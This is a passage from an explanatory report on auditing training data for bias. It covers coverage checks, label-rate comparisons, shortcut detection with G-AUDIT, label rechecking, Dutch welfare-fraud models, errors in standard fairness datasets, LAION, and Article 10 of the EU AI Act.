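Software can automate some of these comparisons. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* describes a tool that generates tests of whether a dataset looks plausible. On the American research cohort All of Us, it correctly flagged that women and groups often missing from research were overrepresented. Such deviations can be deliberate, and according to the paper they do not make a dataset unsuitable for research.

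A dataset can include each group in the right proportion and still have too few people from some groups. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) distinguishes a group's representation rate from its coverage, which requires a minimum number of records. The number of possible combinations of feature values grows quickly as features are added. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents algorithms that find the combinations with too few people.

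A pattern is a set of fixed values, such as "rural and 60 or over", with the other features left open. Its coverage is the number of people in the dataset who match it. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold *τ*. An uncovered pattern is maximal if removing any one of its fixed values would give a covered pattern.

Here is an invented pilot dataset of 1,000 kidney patients.

| | City, under 60 | City, 60 or over | Rural, under 60 | Rural, 60 or over |
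|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| Women | 320 | 125 | 20 | 10 |

With a threshold of 30, a search from general to specific patterns works as follows:

1. Check each single value. The smallest group is rural patients, with 105, so all are covered.
2. Check each pair of values. Only "rural and 60 or over" falls short, with 25 patients. It is maximal because rural patients and patients of 60 or over are both covered. Rural women are just covered, with exactly 30.
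3. Check combinations of three values, but skip older rural men and older rural women. They belong to an uncovered pattern, so they must be uncovered too. Of the other six combinations, only rural women under 60 fall short, with 20.

Of the four uncovered patterns, the algorithm reports only two, older rural patients and younger rural women. Adding five older rural patients would bring the first pattern up to 30, but older rural men and older rural women would then become maximal uncovered patterns, because neither group could have reached 30. Covering every combination of three values would take 45 more patients.

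For larger problems, Asudeh and colleagues repeatedly choose the combination that fills the most gaps. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fast search, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of features. An expert also has to rule out unrealistic combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

In the COMPAS records of 6,889 defendants, the method found 65 maximal uncovered patterns across sex, age, race and marital status, even with a threshold of only 10. Nineteen of these patterns were pairs of values. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended repeatedly.

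To see whether coverage affected predictions, they trained a decision tree on these four features and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. When the training data contained no Hispanic women, the tree was right less than half the time. Its accuracy on this group rose as they added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. With only 20 test cases, though, an accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The label was also based on the number of prior offenses, which is a poor measure of future offending.

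The user has to choose the coverage threshold. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 people per group, or 20 to 50 for minor subgroups. They do not count labels separately, so a covered group of 30 could include just one person with the disease. Coverage also cannot show whether those 30 people are typical of their group.

### Step 3: Compare label rates by group

Suppose 50 percent of patients in group A and 40 percent in group B have a diagnosis of kidney disease in the hospital's full archive. The demographic parity difference for the labels is −10 points. Auditors also use the ratio of the rates, here 0.8, but the ratio can exaggerate differences between groups when the outcome is rare. For example, rates of 1 and 2 percent have the same ratio as rates of 25 and 50 percent. *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure* (2024) reports that, for this reason, a US agency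 that investigates employment discrimination disregards differences of less than 3 points.

The same paper proposes a measure called Uniform Bias, which is easier to interpret. It compares a group's number of positive labels with the number the group would have at the rate of the whole dataset:

Uniform Bias = 1 − (actual positives)/(positives at the overall rate)

In the Adult income data, 1,179 of 10,771 women are high earners. If women were high earners at the overall rate, there would be 2,594. Uniform Bias is therefore 1 − 1,179/2,594 = 0.55, meaning women have 55 percent fewer positive labels than they would with equal rates. The measure treats any difference in rates between groups as bias, so accurate records of breast cancer would score as biased against men.

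The next comparison is between people with similar features. If 80 percent of group A patients with a certain abnormal blood result have a diagnosis, but only 65 percent of group B patients with the same result do, doctors may be missing cases in group B. The blood result may also mean different things in the two groups, or the test may be less accurate for one of them.

Coarse categories can create a false gap in this kind of comparison. Suppose that, in every group, 40 percent of patients aged 60 to 74 have kidney disease and 60 percent of those 75 or over do. If the dataset records only "60 or over", the auditor cannot separate the two age ranges, and a group with a larger share of patients 75 or over will appear to have a higher rate of disease than other groups of the same age.

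| | Aged 60 to 74 | 75 or over | Rate for everyone 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 people, 28 ill | 30 people, 18 ill | 46% |
| Group B | 30 people, 12 ill | 70 people, 42 ill | 54% |

Groups of patients in the same age category then seem to differ in risk by 8 points, although their risk is equal at every age. An auditor should therefore use the original values where possible. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, warn of a related problem, in which binning income concentrates disadvantaged people in the lowest bins. They choose boundaries that spread the groups more evenly across bins, though perfectly even bins may not exist when the groups differ greatly.

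To determine which kind of bias produced a gap, an auditor needs outside evidence or an assumption in addition to the raw and conditional rates.

### Step 4: Test what the features reveal

An auditor can look for proxy features by training a model to predict group membership from the other features, as Ceccon and colleagues did. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out records means that the features contain little information about the group that this type of model can use.

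A dataset can also contain shortcuts unrelated to any protected group. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a collection of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often photographed a ruler beside the tumor. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers with cancer, which would make it unreliable on a patient's phone photographs.

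Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a tool called G-AUDIT to look for such shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026.

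G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the clinic that took an image. **Utility** measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label *Y* from knowing the attribute *A*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose each clinic supplied 100 images, and cancer appears in 80 from the cancer clinic and 20 from the general clinic. If we don't know which clinic an image came from, our uncertainty about whether it shows cancer is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces that to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If half of each clinic's images showed cancer, the mutual information would be zero.

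**Detectability** is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input alone. G-AUDIT predicts the attribute for held-out data, as confident learning does for labels, and calculates the mutual information between the predicted and actual values.

A model might guess which clinic an image came from by recognizing cancer, which would not be a shortcut, so G-AUDIT trains separate models on images with and without cancer. It does not split the data by label if the features affect the label, as when a patient's condition affects survival. Splitting it would create collider bias, as selective testing did in the ECG study.

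The table shows results for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images with labels for malignant and benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores do not directly describe the patient. They probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image, and a model could recover the original image size even after the researchers resized every image. An audit of only age, sex and skin color would have missed these attributes.

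To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to images that was as informative about the label as a real attribute. They trained a model on these images, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. For marks about as informative as the year of collection, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since no hospital is likely to have images in which such an attribute always indicates the wrong label.

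They also tested 5,201 extracts from medical records, which annotators had labeled for stigmatizing language. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can be a proxy for sex or race, since all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female and about 95 percent of the pediatric patients were Black.

High scores do not prove bias. Age, for example, may be a real cause of disease, in which case a model should use it, so Drenkow and colleagues leave experts to decide which attributes are appropriate. The scores also have no fixed thresholds, and their calculation assumes that the recorded labels are correct. G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. It could not flag the ruler directly unless the dataset had a column for rulers, although the clinic column might lead an auditor to it.

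### Step 5: Check the labels

An auditor can check the labels against a second measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared cost with chronic conditions. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and choose among them with experts' help. The method that compared how easily models could learn cost and illness labels is now a tool called AEquity. Its developers also tested it on medical images and a national health survey, according to *Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets* in Becker's Hospital Review.

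If no second measure exists, experts can re-examine a sample of the original cases. In the kidney example, where the main worry is missed diagnoses, the procedure could be:

1. Draw 400 patients at random from those without a diagnosis in each group. Confident learning can suggest suspicious labels, but a sample of suspects would exaggerate the error rate.
2. Ask kidney specialists to judge each case. Hide the original label and, if possible, the patient's group. Have two specialists judge some of the cases independently to see how often they disagree.
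3. Count the labels they overturn. Suppose they find kidney disease in 20 patients from group A (5 percent) and 60 from group B (15 percent).
4. Calculate the gap and its margin of error.

The 95 percent interval for the gap is:

0.15 − 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) = 0.10 ± 0.04

The gap is therefore between about 6 and 14 points. With only 100 patients from each group and the same percentages, it would be between 2 and 18 points.

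These percentages describe patients without a diagnosis. To find the share of ill patients whom doctors missed, the auditor has to apply them to everyone in the archive:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 500 | 400 |
| Recorded negatives | 500 | 600 |
| Recorded negatives who are really ill | 25 (5%) | 90 (15%) |
| All ill patients | 525 | 490 |
| Share of ill patients missed | 4.8% | 18.4% |

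Doctors missed about 5 percent of the ill patients in group A and 18 percent in group B, which is evidence of label bias. Correcting the labels would reduce the gap in illness rates from 10 points to 3.5. The remaining gap could be a real difference or the result of selection bias.

The calculation assumes that every recorded positive is correct. If a tenth of group B's 400 diagnoses were wrong, only 360 would be real. The group would then have 450 ill patients, and doctors would have missed 20 percent of them. A complete check therefore also needs a sample of positives.

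Experts who review the labels can repeat the original mistake if they share the first doctors' assumptions, and they may lack the evidence to correct it. If a patient never had a kidney test, rereading the file may not show whether the patient was ill, and the hospital would have to offer the test.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile summarizes part of an audit in three scores, none of which requires outside data. Here, A is the advantaged group and B is the disadvantaged group.

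**Representation difference** is A's share of the dataset minus B's. It is zero if the groups are equally large.

**Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. An analyst trains a model on part of the dataset and scores the rest. Let AUC(A⁺, B⁻) be the probability that a randomly chosen positive case from A gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case from B, and define the other combinations in the same way. Then:

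separation difference = ½[AUC(A⁺, B⁻) − AUC(B⁺, A⁻)] + ½[AUC(A⁺, A⁻) − AUC(B⁺, B⁻)]

The idea is that wrong labels make positives and negatives harder to separate in group B, which should raise the score.

**AUC for predicting the group** is the proxy test from step 4.

An audit tool is hard to test on real data because nobody knows how much bias the data contain. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives this as a reason to use artificial data with a known amount of bias. Ceccon and colleagues instead added bias to seven existing datasets. On nearly all of them, each score rose with the kind of bias it was designed to detect and changed little otherwise. The exception was the separation difference on COMPAS, which hardly changed when they flipped labels. Some scores also became unstable when almost all of a group was missing.

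Weak proxies for group membership probably explain the COMPAS result. Suppose the features carry no information about group membership, and a model separates correctly labeled positives and negatives with an AUC of 0.80. Randomly flipping some of group B's positive labels records some high-scoring people as negative, so AUC(B⁺, B⁻) falls to, say, 0.72. AUC(A⁺, B⁻) also falls to 0.72 because it uses the same false negatives. The separation difference is ½(0.72 − 0.80) + ½(0.80 − 0.72) = 0. The two halves cancel however many labels are wrong, so a low separation difference does not rule out label bias.

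A high score does not prove it either. In the clinic example used earlier to define fairness measures, the model was perfectly calibrated for both groups if the labels were correct. Its four AUCs give:

½(0.869 − 0.654) + ½(0.788 − 0.744) = 0.13

The score is positive mainly because group A has a higher illness rate and more patients with high scores. If doctors had missed 15 ill patients in group B, the recorded labels, and therefore the score, would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

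Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile has no thresholds for excessive bias and is only useful for comparing datasets. The representation difference shows why a general threshold would be hard to set. White people make up 89 percent of their Folktables data, so the score is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. That score would be alarming if the target population were evenly divided, but accurate if the population were also 89 percent white. They suggest setting limits according to the target population, which again requires reference data.

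The profile can still help a developer choose what to try. It showed strong proxies for marital status in Adult and weak ones for race in Folktables. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the measured unfairness in Adult but made little difference in Folktables.

### Auditing data that nobody may see

When an auditor cannot look at individual records for privacy reasons, the data holder may instead publish figures with random noise added for differential privacy. For a simple count, this noise commonly has an average size of 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. If *ε* is 0.1, a count is typically wrong by about 10 people. That hardly matters for a group of 10,000 but makes a count of 15 almost useless.

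In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) developed three measures that work despite the noise added for differential privacy. An analyst first states which columns should be independent, such as income and sex, or income and sex among people who work the same hours. The measures then estimate how strongly the columns depend on each other, how many records would have to change to make them independent, and how much the most influential records contribute to the dependence.

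In tests on five datasets, the private measures stayed close to the versions without noise. The results depend on which relationships the analyst treats as unfair. For example, one criterion tested on the Adult dataset was that income should not depend on education. Vologdin and colleagues expected the data to violate it, because education often leads to higher pay.

### Tracing a decision to suspect labels

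A person who receives an unfavorable prediction from a trained model may want to know whether it depended on a few doubtful labels. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes a search for a small set of training labels that would have changed the prediction if they had been different.

The method ranks labels partly by using linear regression as a simple substitute for the neural network. In linear regression, the prediction for a new person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

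*ŷ* = Σ *z*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

The weight *z*ᵢ depends only on the features. Suppose a loan applicant's score is 0.47 and the cutoff is 0.50. If a past applicant has a weight of 0.04 and a label of 0, changing that label to 1 raises the new applicant's score to 0.51. The method also ranks past cases higher if they activate the same parts of the network as the new case. It then flips the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes.

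Kim and colleagues allowed changes to at most 0.1 percent of the labels in four larger datasets. For 9 to 22 percent of the people they tested, depending on the dataset, they found a set of labels whose change reversed the prediction. Choosing labels at random or by simple similarity succeeded for only 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

A reversal shows that a prediction is fragile, but the labels behind it may still be correct, because the method would flip a correct label as readily as a wrong one. In an audit, the method is best used to produce a short list of labels for experts to re-examine. It cannot replace a check before training because it needs a trained model.

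### When group data are missing

Many datasets do not record race, disability or other protected attributes. An auditor can still document where the data came from, check coverage across other features and measure the overall rate of wrong labels, but cannot tell whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

The most direct solution is to ask a random sample of people for the missing information. About 400 people from a group are enough to estimate its label rate to within 5 percentage points. If the group makes up 5 percent of the dataset, reaching 400 of its members would require asking about 8,000 people. Those who refuse may also differ from those who answer.

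A cheaper method is to infer group membership from names or addresses. Mistakes usually make the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50 percent of one and 30 percent of the other have the positive label. If the software puts a random 20 percent of each group in the other, the measured rates are 46 and 34 percent, so the gap is 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

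The correction fails if the software's mistakes are related to the label. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the software identifies everyone in group A correctly but assigns 200 people from group B to group A. If 150 of those 200 have positive labels, perhaps because more successful people live in areas where group A is the majority, the apparent rates are 54 and 19 percent, and the gap looks much larger than it is. Auditors therefore need to check the software against known group membership, separately for people with positive and negative labels.

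If only some records lack group data, leaving those records out can introduce selection bias. Drenkow and colleagues excluded skin images with any missing attribute, so their scores apply only to images with complete records. An auditor can at least treat "unknown" as a separate group and compare its label rate and features with those of the other groups.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Comparing men with women and then Black people with white people can miss bias against groups defined by both sex and race. Suppose a dataset has 100 people in each of four groups, and 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women have positive labels. The positive rate is 50 percent for each sex and each race, but it is 40 percent for white women and Black men and 60 percent for the other two groups. *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues) extends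 Uniform Bias to combinations of attributes for this reason.

Measuring bias across combinations of attributes is difficult because the groups quickly become small. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) divided the face dataset FairFace into 126 groups by race, age and gender. The training set has 86,744 images, but the smallest age category has only 842. Even if these were spread evenly over race and gender, each group in that category would have only about 60.

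Results for small groups are also imprecise. In a group of 30 people, which meets the usual rule of thumb for coverage, a label rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. One option is to merge categories. In their intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues combined or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people, such as Guatemalan and Honduran patients. Merging gives a more precise average but can hide differences between the merged groups, so an auditor should also report the original counts.

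Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 126 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, about six will appear to differ by chance even if none really does. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁶, or 99.8 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/126, or 0.0004. This makes false alarms rare but real differences harder to find. In a group of 100 people, a label rate would have to differ from an expected 50 percent by about 18 points to be significant, compared with 10 points for a single test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

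An auditor can avoid some of this loss by choosing a few main comparisons in step 1, before seeing the label rates. The auditor can then explore the remaining groups using half of the data, and test any large gap on the other half or on a new sample of labels that experts re-examine.

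## Audits of real datasets, and the law on examining training data

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have built several models to predict welfare fraud and trained them on cases that someone had already chosen to report or investigate. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay their benefits. The model it used to select recipients for audits rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risks.

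According to an analysis that Favier and colleagues cite, the training data drew heavily on tips from the public. They suggest this may have caused selection bias, since Dutch citizens were plausibly more likely to report a foreigner than a Dutch person for the same offense.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 families, 100 of them fraudulent. If neighbors report 30 of the fraudulent families in one group and 10 in the other, the records will show three times as much fraud in the first group. All 40 records are correct, so rechecking them would not reveal the problem. If officials counted unconfirmed tips as fraud, the data would also have label bias.

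Writing down where the records came from would have been enough to raise this concern before training, but to measure the bias, the tax administration would have had to investigate some families at random. The choice of inputs was also at fault. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly because it had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator, which anyone who read the list of inputs could have noticed.

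From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients and investigated those with the highest scores. It had trained the model on past investigations, so the labels were selective, covering only people the city had already investigated. Journalists who obtained the code and data found that scores appeared to depend on gender and on language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

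As van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, the city could have identified these biases before deployment by examining the model's categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. That would probably have caught the language variable, but it could not have shown whether migrant mothers' higher scores came from real differences in their claims or from earlier investigators' choices. Rotterdam would again have needed random investigations to determine that.

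### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model meant to help the city investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly gave an applicant's gender or racial background. If an application scored above 0.56, it went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

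Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the project in 2025. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The training data overrepresented cases labeled "investigation-worthy". More than half of the past cases had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

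The excess of positive labels affects what a score means. If the past cases differed from new applications only in their share of positives, selection multiplied the odds of a positive label by a constant. Suppose the true share was 7 percent and the share in the training data was 50 percent. Someone with a score of 0.56 then has odds of 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a risk of about 9 percent. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cutoff was probably too low.

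The city had to choose a measure of fairness. The table shows four of them for its original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

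The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures imply that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants had a positive label. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize all four measures.

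Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among people with a positive label, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among people with a negative label. The gap almost disappeared, but the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach. Amsterdam promised in the Dutch algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

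The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered all incoming applications.

| Stage | Who was more likely to face a needless investigation |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women, and people with only Dutch nationality |
| Original model | People without Dutch citizenship (by 30 percent), and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal |
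| Reweighted model, pilot | Women (by 22 percent), and people with Dutch nationality |

The pilot also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, so it might have learned their habits. But the original model had learned from similar records and was biased in the opposite direction on nationality. City staff also decided at every stage which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgments could have altered the measured bias.

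An audit before training could have found the excess of positive labels and measured how subjective the labels were, but it could not have guaranteed that a correction would last. The city chose reweighting without knowing which bias had caused the gap, and reweighting does not correct wrong labels.

### Errors in the standard research datasets

Researchers first test most fairness methods on a few public datasets. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues surveyed more than 200 datasets in 2022 and found that researchers used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit most often. All three have serious faults.

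The **Adult** dataset comes from a 1994 survey, and its label records whether a person earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding and colleagues, showed that this cutoff was at the 76th percentile of American incomes overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts that nobody earned more than $50,000 would be correct for 89 percent of women. Changing the cutoff would also change the gap between men and women in the same data.

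Ding and colleagues recovered the actual incomes from the original survey and found that the measured effects of fairness methods changed substantially when they used other income cutoffs. They created Folktables as a replacement, with five prediction tasks based on a much larger and more recent census survey. The income task includes about 1.7 million people for 2018 alone. Researchers can also use Folktables to compare states and years, and Ding and colleagues found that results from one state often did not hold in another. Folktables still records unequal incomes accurately, so any historical bias remains.

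ProPublica made an error when it assembled the **COMPAS** dataset. To measure rearrest within two years, the journalists needed people whose records covered two full years, but they applied this rule only to people without a new arrest. Matias Barenstein discovered the mistake in 2019 and calculated that the dataset had over 40 percent too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

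This selection bias depends on the label, so it affects some measures much more than others. Correcting it changes the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, because that share depends on how many reoffenders the dataset contains. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same label. ProPublica's main finding, the racial gap in those error rates, therefore still holds.

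In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Michelle Bao and colleagues made a broader objection to using such records as benchmarks. Arrest is a problematic proxy for offending, and the records also depend on decisions by police, prosecutors and judges that the dataset does not show. A method that makes predictions fairer on this dataset may not make court decisions fairer, because a judge can override the score. Cleaning the COMPAS data would not resolve this objection, and no dataset has replaced COMPAS the way Folktables can replace Adult.

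**German Credit** describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Ulrike Grömping traced its history in 2019 and found that the widely used version explained many of its codes wrongly. It listed 963 borrowers as foreign workers, when the correct number was 37. One code that researchers had read as "female" also included single men, so nobody can reliably tell the borrowers' sex, and studies that used the dataset to compare men and women were not comparing those two groups. Grömping published a corrected version, South German Credit.

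The original compilers also deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, so 30 percent of the sample is bad. Ceccon and colleagues report that 73 percent of borrowers over 25 and 58 percent of younger ones have a good label, a gap of 15 points. If only 5 percent of the bank's loans were bad, and the compilers sampled both age groups in the same way, the true odds of a good loan would be about eight times the odds in the dataset. The rates would then be 96 and 92 percent, a gap of 4 points.

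These faults matter less for experiments that add a known bias and measure the change than for claims about real lenders or courts. But an experiment that treats "female" in German Credit as a protected group gives a meaningless result, even if it is carefully run.

### Image and text collections from the web

People can't document billions of items by hand, so auditors of large collections search them, take samples or label them with models. Audits of this kind found the dialect bias in C4's filters. In 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew a collection of 80 million small images because an early audit of image data by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among its labels. The same year, ImageNet's creators reported that 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people were potentially offensive.

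The most closely examined collection is LAION, named after the German nonprofit that publishes it. It pairs links to web images with the text that accompanied them. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined a version with 400 million pairs and found pornography and racist and sexist stereotypes, sometimes in response to harmless search terms.

A larger dataset did not reliably reduce bias. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane et al., 2024) used standardized portraits to compare models trained on 400 million image-text pairs with models trained on two billion. The extra data raised the probability of labeling a Black man as a criminal by 65 percent among the larger models but lowered it by 20 percent among the smaller ones.

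Leander Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to label the apparent gender and race of people in the 400-million version, covering more than 276 million appearances. People who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately with content about crime. Simple counts of how often each gender appeared with other content explained 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in two widely used models. This is some of the best evidence that such bias comes largely from data, although the tools that assigned gender and race may make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

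A different problem forced LAION to act. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the five-billion-pair version included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Removing the links was necessary, but it left the collection's demographic balance essentially unchanged, and models trained on the earlier version remained in circulation.

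### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The main law on examining training data is Article 10 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. It covers high-risk systems, including many that rank job applicants, score borrowers or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The duties fall on the provider, the organization that develops a system or has it developed. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text, whose main requirements correspond to different kinds of bias.

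| Requirement | Kind of bias it can reveal |
|---|---|
| State assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" | Label bias, especially from proxy labels |
| Use data that are "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose | Selection bias |
| Use data that are free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | Label bias and missing records |
| Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination | Any kind, including historical bias |
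| Pay particular attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs | Feedback, as in predictive policing |

Accurate records of an unequal world could pass the tests for errors and representativeness. The duty to examine data for biases is wider because it depends on the data's likely effects. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

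As of December 2026, these duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reasons for the postponement were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

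Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A city that put a welfare model into service in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 10 applied.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, health and religion. Auditors need such data to compare groups. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which already applies.

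Providers of high-risk systems can use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, can now do the same, although Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. In January 2026, two European data protection bodies recommended keeping the exception limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

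Anyone who relies on the exception must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not let other parties see it, and keep records of why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The last two conditions could hinder a good audit. Outside auditors cannot receive the records, though they can send tests for the data holder to run, as Lighthouse Reports did. Early deletion is harder to work around. Amsterdam's bias seemed to be gone after the reweighting but appeared in another form a year or more later. An organization that deletes its ethnicity data as soon as a correction seems to work may have to collect the data again to find out whether the correction lasted.

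### The European standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 10 into procedures. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers.

The first such citation, on October 14, 2026, was for a quality management standard. The two standards closest to Article 10 are still drafts. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary from Portail Qualité, listed both as under development in July 2026.

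- **prEN 18283** covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Its public consultation opened in October 2026, as Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*.
- **prEN 18284** covers the quality and governance of datasets. According to the German standards institute DIN, it defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

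Some earlier documents on the same subjects exist, but *Standardised bias?* points out that they are technical recommendations and specifications, not standards.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the consultation went well. They would then address any comments in the next version, so a fault pointed out now could remain in the first. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

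### Rules in US states

American states regulate training data less directly, mostly through disclosure and employment law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information, but does not require them to look for bias. California's employment regulations of October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to customize a system for them, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

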